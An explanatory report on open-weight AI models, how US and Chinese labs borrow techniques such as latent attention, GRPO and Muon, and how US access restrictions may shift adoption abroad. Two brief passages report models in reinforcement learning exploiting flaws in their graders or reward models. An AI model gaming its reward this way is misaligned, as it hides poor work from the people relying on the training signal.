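# Open-weight AI releases, learning between US and Chinese labs, and the effect of US access restrictions on adoption abroad

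## Open weights, frontier labs and US access restrictions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's chat window or API (an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and get answers back). At the end of 2026, US companies make the strongest models and keep them closed, while Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight ones. This split has prompted two causal claims. The first is that the leading US companies learn from what Chinese developers publish. The second is that US restrictions on chips and models push developers, firms and governments in other countries toward Chinese open models.

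### What an open release contains

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, which are called parameters or weights. The developer first runs the network over an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps). Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that specialized chips make available to a lab for experiments, training and serving users.

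A trained model's weights are a large file. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The whole model fits in the memory of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. Anyone who has the file can run the model in private, retrain it on their own data or remove its safeguards. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of model release, contrasts this with a hosted model, whose provider can monitor users, cut them off or withdraw the product. A government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

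Alongside the weights, developers usually publish a technical report on the model's design and training, and sometimes code. They usually withhold the training data and the record of failed experiments, so a rival lab that downloads the model gets neither. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include data and code as well as weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since much but not all of their data is public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

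DeepSeek's models and most of Alibaba's Qwen models come with standard permissive licenses that allow modification and resale. Meta attached more conditions to Muse Spark Open. A company that deploys the model in its products needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million a month. The terms also cover the model's outputs, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, so it is unclear whether others may train on those outputs. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, is known as distillation. It also works on closed models, since anyone with access to the service can collect its answers.

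### Who publishes weights in December 2026

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The main ones today are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three keep the weights of their flagship models private, but OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

In 2023 the notable open-weight models were Western. Lambert's timeline for that year has four entries, two from Meta's Llama family and two from the French company Mistral. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 had caught Chinese labs unprepared, and many at first built on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Its capability and efficiency startled investors, and the chip company Nvidia suffered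 the largest single-day loss in US stock market history. Lambert lists nine more key models between R1 and August 2026, all Chinese except gpt-oss.

R1 mattered more as a signal than as a tool. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They contrast it with two Chinese models from mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the contrast helps date the change. Chinese developers took the lead among open models in 2025, and their models became serious competitors for paid work about a year later.

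Between those two moments, in April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as the company's first AI model without open weights. Quartz reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta released a small open model in August, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and Muse Spark Open on October 15. Chinese open-weight models had already led for more than a year, but Meta's retreat removed, for six months, the US company with the longest record of competing with them. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the US startup Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open still ranked behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed.

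The ranking of the top open-weight models has changed again since then. Moonshot released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which makes it far too large for the pair of desktop machines that can hold Meta's model. On December 1, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which became the best US open-weight model.

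An open-weight model's capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this on an index that combines many tests, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Ergo was 177 days behind. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had a lag of 71 days at its release in July 2024 and R1 one of 130 days, so an unusually small gap does not explain R1's fame.

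These figures probably understate the lead of closed models. Raschka notes that labs hold unreleased models that may have reached the same scores earlier. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training data, Opus 5.5 scores 85.3 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon is not a neutral judge, because it chose the tasks, was promoting a rival to Kimi, and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose models it also sells through its cloud service.

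### Three kinds of access restriction

An access restriction is a government or company rule that limits who may obtain chips, computing services or models. Chip controls limit how much compute a country's developers can assemble, but do not restrict access to finished models. A company's refusal of service keeps certain customers from using a finished model, regardless of what chips they own. Government orders about a particular model can bar foreigners from using a US model or bar a foreign model from US offices.

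US AI companies first refused service based on users' location. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's products were unavailable in China, though some people there reached US chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic's terms also excluded China, and that month the company added a restriction based on who owns the customer.

- October 7, 2022: the US Commerce Department announced license requirements for selling China the most powerful computing chips and the equipment to make them. The reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) are chiefly military, including weapons design and faster battlefield decisions.
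- January 13, 2025: the department made public the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. It also put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).
- May 13, 2025: the department announced the rule's withdrawal, two days before companies had to start complying.
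- September 5, 2025: Anthropic barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever that organization operates.
- June 2026: a US government order suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's Claude models.
- October 2026: the Department of Homeland Security shut DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, as Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report.
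- November 19, 2026: a rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which writers often cite as a restriction that drove other countries away, was formally in force from January 2025 but was withdrawn before the end of the 120 days that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters to comply with most of it. The rule therefore denied chips to hardly anyone, and any effect it had on behavior abroad came from governments expecting to be denied them. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration promised a replacement, but the law firm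 Baker McKenzie noted that it gave neither a timeline nor the intended content.

Anthropic's ownership test covers people a geographic block misses, such as the staff of a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Anthropic justified the test by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and work with the intelligence services, and that such customers could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation. A commentator quoted by TRT World called the test the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

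In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls, which would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm over the proposal was overdone because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but the same framework could later be used to hold back Chinese weights.

### The two claims, step by step

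The first claim is about technique transfer, which means one lab using a method that another lab devised, whether it learned the method from a paper, code or released weights. Four things must be true for open releases to carry techniques back to the leading US companies.

1. An open release reveals enough about a method for a rival lab to reproduce it.
2. Frontier labs do reproduce it, and use it in their own models.
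3. The method originated with the open-weight developer, which had not itself learned it from a frontier lab by distillation or some other route.
4. The frontier labs gain enough from the exchange to matter, set against what they give away.

The second step is the hardest to observe because frontier labs publish little about how they train their models. When labs on both sides use the same method, one may have copied the other, or both may have found it independently.

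The claim about restrictions has a longer chain, and its first link lies inside China.

1. Chip controls give Chinese developers reason to publish weights, or at least do not stop them from making open models good enough to compete.
2. A US restriction, or the fear of one, sends users abroad in search of a model that Washington cannot switch off.
3. Those users settle on a Chinese open model, when they could have chosen another US service or an open model from the United States or Europe.
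4. Enough of them do so for Chinese models to be in wide use.
5. Wide use turns into lasting influence.

Commey's model was built to study whether withholding a dangerous model delays attackers or defenders more, but it also helps with the middle of this chain. A restriction delays only people who lack a substitute. In Commey's model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a rate λ, which is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to that group, including foreign releases. The average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, defenders have a λ of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. A new route with the same rate would halve that wait. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, but the same reasoning applies here. A user who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, or pay someone else to run it, already has almost no wait for anything that model can do. If that user loses access to a US model, they lose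 only the margin by which it is better.

The same reasoning makes the effect of restrictions hard to isolate. If a Chinese open model is nearly as good, many users will choose it even without restrictions because it costs less. Mozilla put the best open model in September 2026 three index points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise says the US bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Attributing a switch to a restriction therefore requires some estimate of what the same users would have done without it.

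### Why mindshare has to be inferred

The second claim ultimately predicts a change in mindshare, the extent to which developers, firms, researchers and governments treat one country's models as their default. Nobody can observe mindshare directly. A closed model's provider can at least see every request, but a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody outside the company can measure its use.

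Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of use. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, tracks downloads from Hugging Face and the number of tokens processed each day through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. Researchers can use OpenRouter's figures to calculate a token share, the fraction of all text processed on a platform that goes through a given group of models. Download counts do not show how much a model is used, since one download may serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a bank for a year. A token share leaves out everyone who does not use the platform, and the omitted use can be very large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, just one of the US companies that host open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, though this total does not show which countries the models came from.

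Surveys come closer to measuring which models developers use by default, but the results are mixed. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. A developer who uses both might send routine jobs to Qwen and difficult ones to Claude. Download and token counts would strongly reflect the routine use of Qwen, but would give little indication of which model the developer would miss more.

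## What an open release reveals to a rival lab

How much US labs can learn from a Chinese release depends on what it contains. DeepSeek publishes long technical reports along with its weights. A rival can recover one of its techniques, multi-head latent attention, from the downloaded files, because it is a change to the model's design. It reduces the memory the model needs while generating text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method, so a rival has to read about it. DeepSeek used it to turn a base model into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, names both techniques as examples of good research taste.

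### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. For every token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with each earlier token's key, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match more closely. It then adds up the values, scaled by these weights. Many units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the process repeats in every layer of the network.

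The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, the cache for one text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes. That is more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip, and the model's weights take another 140 gigabytes. The cache also limits speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that producing a token involves little arithmetic for the amount of stored data the chip has to fetch, so memory access becomes the bottleneck.

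DeepSeek adopted latent attention in its V2 model and kept it in V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions. V3 has 128 heads, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. Ordinary attention would have to store a key and a value for every head:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

Latent attention stores a compressed version instead, in four steps.

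1. Each layer receives a vector of 7,168 numbers for the token. It multiplies this vector by a matrix that reduces it to a "latent" vector of 512 numbers.
2. The layer computes a separate key of 64 numbers, which carries information about the token's position in the text. All 128 heads share it.
3. The cache keeps only these two vectors.
4. When the heads need their keys and values, two further matrices expand the latent vector back into 128 keys and 128 values.

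The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. Some of that saving loses no information, because a layer with ordinary attention computes all 32,768 numbers from the same 7,168. Going down to 512 does discard information, but the compression matrices are trained with the rest of the model, so training can preserve what is useful for prediction. DeepSeek's report says that performance remains comparable to ordinary attention, and refers to V2 for the evidence.

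The 57-fold saving is relative to a design that many of V3's rivals had already abandoned. *GQA* (2023), a paper from Google, introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama-3-70B, which uses this method, has 64 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token per layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists the same amount for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. V3's latent attention makes the cache in each layer about 3.6 times smaller than in these models.

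| Model | Attention | Numbers per token per layer | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, if it used ordinary attention | Full | 32,768 | 61 | 3,998 KB |
| V3 | Latent | 576 | 61 | 70 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB |
| Llama-3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB |

The last column assumes two bytes per number. Comparing the bottom three rows, Zhao and colleagues find that the other two models need 4.7 and about 7.3 times as much cache as V3. The difference is partly due to those models having more layers. V3 needs about 9 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens.

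The case for latent attention depends on how well a model performs with a cache of a given size, not on cache size alone. An older design, multi-query attention, can make the cache even smaller by having all the heads share a single key and value. With 128 numbers in each, it would store only 256 numbers per token per layer, less than half of what V3 stores. A rival can read the latent attention design in an afternoon, but to find out whether it beats grouped-query attention in its own models, it has to train models with each.

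### Group relative policy optimization

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A high reward means little by itself, since the question may have been easy. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from each reward. The difference is called the attempt's advantage.

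Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier and widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network called a value model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to do without it. A value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it requires much more memory and computation. It also has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this gets harder with long reasoning, because the model in training may later revise or contradict what it has written.

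GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model gives four answers to a math problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, which puts the correct answer 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, up to a limit on the size of each update. The model is also penalized for drifting too far from a reference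 copy.

The formula gives more weight to rare results. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been correct, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would provide no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

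Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 64 answers to each question. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. A year later, Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from V3's base model without human-written examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set format, and at each of 10,400 training steps they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its score on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

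GRPO probably deserves only part of the credit. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues compare it with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the setting λ at its default of 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO with λ at 1. A frontier lab with a well-tuned PPO would therefore mainly save memory and computation by switching to GRPO. The more valuable lesson of R1-Zero may have been that such a simple reward, applied to a large enough base model, could produce long and effective reasoning.

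### Reading a design from the weights and code

A published model has to include its complete architecture, or nobody could run it. V3's files contain the matrix that reduces 7,168 numbers to 512 and the matrices that expand them again. DeepSeek's inference code, the software that runs the finished model, shows how they fit together. A competent rival could have worked out latent attention from these files even if DeepSeek had written nothing about it.

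GRPO leaves no comparable trace in the released files. R1 has the same architecture as V3, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Only the values of the weights differ. The files don't show how many answers DeepSeek sampled per question or how it rewarded them. They also contain no value model, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek trained without one, since the finished model would not need it.

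The weights reveal some techniques only in part. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. For each token, such a layer chooses 8 of 256 experts and also uses one that is always active. To prevent a few experts from handling most of the text while the others sit idle, V3 adds a correction to each expert's score before choosing. After each training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The final corrections are in the weights, because the model needs them to choose experts. Only the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of each adjustment, which was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of training and zero after that.

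A rival that has read the design still has to pay for training. It cannot copy V3's compression matrices into its own model, because they were trained together with V3's other weights. *GQA* describes a way to convert an existing model to a key-sharing design without training it from scratch. The developer averages the model's key and value matrices, then continues training for a small fraction of the original run so that the model can adapt.

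### What only a report can teach

R1's recipe is much longer than the GRPO formula. Guo and colleagues first trained V3's base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero had mixed languages and was hard to follow. After a round of reinforcement learning, they sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and combined them with other material into about 800,000 examples, which they used to train the base model. A second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 used rewards based on a model's estimate of human preferences, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. The paper also reports that the work used 147,000 hours of chip time, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price, on top of the cost of V3.

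With these instructions, a well-equipped lab can attempt something very similar. A few gaps remain, even in the mathematics. For example, the "std" in the GRPO formula could mean either of two common definitions of standard deviation. The example above divides by four, but the other definition would divide by three and give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. With R1's groups of 16, the two versions differ by only about 3%, so a rival could safely ignore the difference. Training code would show which definition was used, but the code released with R1 was for running the model.

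A developer can also publish a training method without publishing a model. Shao and colleagues' description of GRPO, for example, would have been just as informative if DeepSeek had kept every weight private. If a US lab adopted GRPO, that would therefore be evidence that it learns from Chinese research papers, but not that it learns from open weights. Releasing the weights does make the paper more credible, because outsiders can test whether the model performs as described. It also lets a rival distill the model's reasoning in bulk.

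### Data, failed attempts and know-how

DeepSeek discloses less about its data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the first stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens, with more languages and a higher share of mathematics and programming than V2's data. It does not list the sources or their proportions. Guo and colleagues count their reinforcement learning questions by subject, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, and describe how they assembled them. They promise to make the data public, but their paper has "xxx" in place of the address. Reviewers received the data as an attachment.

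R1 is therefore an open-weight model with an unusually good report, not what *Puro-2B* (2026) calls an "open-recipe" release, such as OLMo. The missing data matters even to a lab that doesn't want to copy the model. According to *Instella* (2025), which presents a small, fully open model, outsiders without the data struggle to check whether test questions leaked into training or to study how the mix of texts affects a model's abilities.

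A model's weights contain some information about its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the weights to select texts from a large public collection as a substitute for the data used in fine-tuning, the later and smaller part of training. A model trained on the selected texts performed nearly as well as the original. These texts may not be the ones the developer used, but they may be enough for a rival that wants similar performance.

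DeepSeek published a few failed experiments, which are useful to a rival because they show what to avoid. Guo and colleagues tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but the steps were hard to define and grade, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but a text had too many possible continuations. Early reinforcement learning runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Knowing this could keep a rival from testing the method on a small model and giving up. The pattern did not hold in another experiment in the same paper, where a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow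 instructions.

These are a small selection from a much larger body of work. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers the official training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Their cost is unknown, but Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), use more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek is similar, most of the compute behind its models went into work that outsiders know only in outline.

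Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down, is the hardest thing to transfer. DeepSeek's settings for GRPO show why a list of numbers cannot replace it. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a strength of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1. Guo and colleagues also warn that setting the limit on each update too low degrades performance, and setting it too high can make training unstable. They give the value that worked for their model, but that value alone does not show how to find the right one for a different model. While training V3, DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each of its H800 chips for moving data between chips, and a lab with other hardware would have to reconsider that choice.

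This missing knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind than for a university group. Frontier labs already employ people who know how to stabilize a large training run, and they have the compute to repeat an experiment until it works. They may lack only a design or a promising idea.

### Knowing that a result is possible

A lab can also learn something from a model whose developer publishes neither weights nor methods. Once a competitor has shown that a result is possible, a lab can put money and staff into reproducing it with much less fear that the goal is out of reach. OpenAI kept o1, the first reasoning model, closed when it released it in September 2024, yet several other labs had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close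 to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

OpenAI's o1 had already shown that reasoning models worked before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's paper added a specific method for building one, and the open weights let anyone test the resulting model. OpenAI may have learned little even from the method, since it had built o1 by its own. Labs still looking for an approach stood to gain more, because they could skip some of the experiments needed to find one that works. They would still have had to train their own model, which Epoch AI estimates takes roughly three months even for a lab that understands a competitor's method on the day of release.

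## Whether frontier labs use what open releases reveal

Several US startups and developers of open models have described how they use what Chinese labs release, but none of them is a frontier lab. There is much less public evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The most specific evidence is a prediction that Anthropic's chief executive made in January 2025.

### Cursor's Composer 2

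In the least disputable case, a US company built a model directly on open weights. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, but didn't say so in its launch post. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer spotted an internal identifier for Kimi in Cursor's API responses, and a Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and said Cursor used Kimi under an authorized commercial partnership.

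Cursor has since been open about building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Rush thanked the team behind Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the choice of base model. The candidates it names, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are all Chinese. Cursor tested their programming knowledge, their ability to track a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained Kimi further, mostly on code, and finished with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

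| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor made these measurements itself. Composer 2 has an advantage on CursorBench because the tasks come from Cursor's engineers and the model was trained with the same tools that run the test. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may also be smaller than it looks, since Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 there, which would put Composer 2 less than a point ahead.

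Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from Kimi, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Cursor could probably have paid for the chips to train a base model of the same size. By starting from Kimi, it also avoided having to assemble the data, run the preliminary experiments and wait for the result.

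Cursor used methods as well as weights from Chinese labs. Its training software uses DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek published for moving data between experts on different chips. Cursor also uses a modified version of GRPO that keeps the group average as the baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four correct answers, and a small style bonus leaves three with a reward of 1 and the fourth with 0.98. The original formula gives the fourth answer an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get among three correct ones, while Cursor's version gives it −0.015.

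DeepSeek's latent attention reached Cursor through Moonshot, which had built Kimi K2.5 with it. Cursor had to adapt its training software to handle it. Cursor and another company, Colfax, also added support for the "DeepSeek shapes" to FlashAttention 4, a public library for computing attention, so the library's other users can benefit too. These shapes are keys of 192 numbers, matching V3's 128 plus 64 for position, and values of 128 numbers.

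Cursor also experimented on a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave the model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and found that better prediction of code led to higher rewards later. A lab can run this kind of test on any open base model, even if it doesn't plan to sell the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5, the next version of Cursor's model, still starts from Kimi K2.5.

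### Kimi as a teacher for Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's startup, trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and its weights are public. Axios covered the release in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (July 2026). Thinking Machines says on its site that post-training began with fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This distillation used a small fraction of the compute. Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

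The early stage may have mattered more than its share of compute suggests. Imitating a capable model quickly gets a new model to the point where some of its attempts succeed, which gives reinforcement learning a signal to work with. Measuring how much this helped Inkling would require training a version without Kimi's data.

Inkling's strengths differ from those of its teacher, Kimi K2.5. In the company's comparison, Inkling scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 51.3% for Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi leads by 50.2% to 46.0% when both can use tools.

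The choice of teacher may also reflect what was legally available. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, points out that a US company can lawfully train on Kimi's answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of theirs. Sequoia wants US frontier labs to sell other US companies the right to train on their models' answers. If they did, a startup in the same position might well choose Claude or GPT over Kimi.

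### What US developers took from DeepSeek's architecture

Thinking Machines says Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts to choose from, as in V3, but Inkling uses six of them for each token instead of eight, plus two that are always active instead of one. Inkling also uses DeepSeek's adjustable corrections to spread work among the experts.

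*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a longer list of borrowed methods. Trinity Large is a US open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Its developers followed an earlier DeepSeek paper for the layout of the experts and DeepSeek-V3 for an additional penalty on using them unevenly. They also copied the main pattern that V3's software uses to split text into words and punctuation before turning it into tokens.

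They also found a weakness in DeepSeek's balancing method. V3's correction always moves by the same amount, whether an expert is slightly or severely underused, so it can overshoot the right value and keep jumping back and forth across it. When early runs of Trinity Large became unstable, Sirovatka and colleagues made the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

step = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × shortfall)

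The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. An expert that receives 10% fewer tokens than average gets a step of about 0.0001, one that receives 1% fewer gets about 0.00001, and no step can exceed 0.0005. The full method also keeps the average correction at zero and smooths the steps over time. Because the developers published the method, DeepSeek can adopt the improvement in turn.

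Neither model uses latent attention. Trinity uses grouped-query attention, and Inkling's eight key and value heads suggest something similar. Both instead limit the size of the cache by having most layers, three out of four in Trinity and five out of six in Inkling, look back only over a short window of recent text. Both models' developers clearly knew DeepSeek's work well, so their choice shows that labs may not adopt a technique even when it is admired and fully described.

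### Muon's path from the United States to China and back

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's training errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for large models. In 2024 the US researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published an alternative called Muon, which works on weights arranged in matrices. The proposed change to a matrix is usually large in a few directions and very small in others, and Muon evens out these differences. If the change is written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1.

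Muon first succeeded with small models. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used library for training neural networks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon matched the performance of OpenAI's old GPT-2 XL about 25% faster than one trained with AdamW. Nobody had shown that this advantage would hold in a large model. Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot tested this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) and found that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with more parameters and more text. They fixed this with two changes.

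1. They added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Without it, some weights kept growing until they threatened the precision of the calculation.
2. They rescaled each change according to the shape of its matrix. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, UVᵀ has a typical entry of 1/√max(A, B). That is 0.012 for a matrix of 7,168 by 512 but 0.044 for one of 512 by 512, so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones too fast. Multiplying by 0.2 × √max(A, B) brings the typical entry to 0.2 in every matrix.

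Moonshot's version of Muon makes updates about the same size as AdamW's, which are usually 0.2 to 0.4, so a lab that switches to it can keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW for the same performance. The company used its version to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the code.

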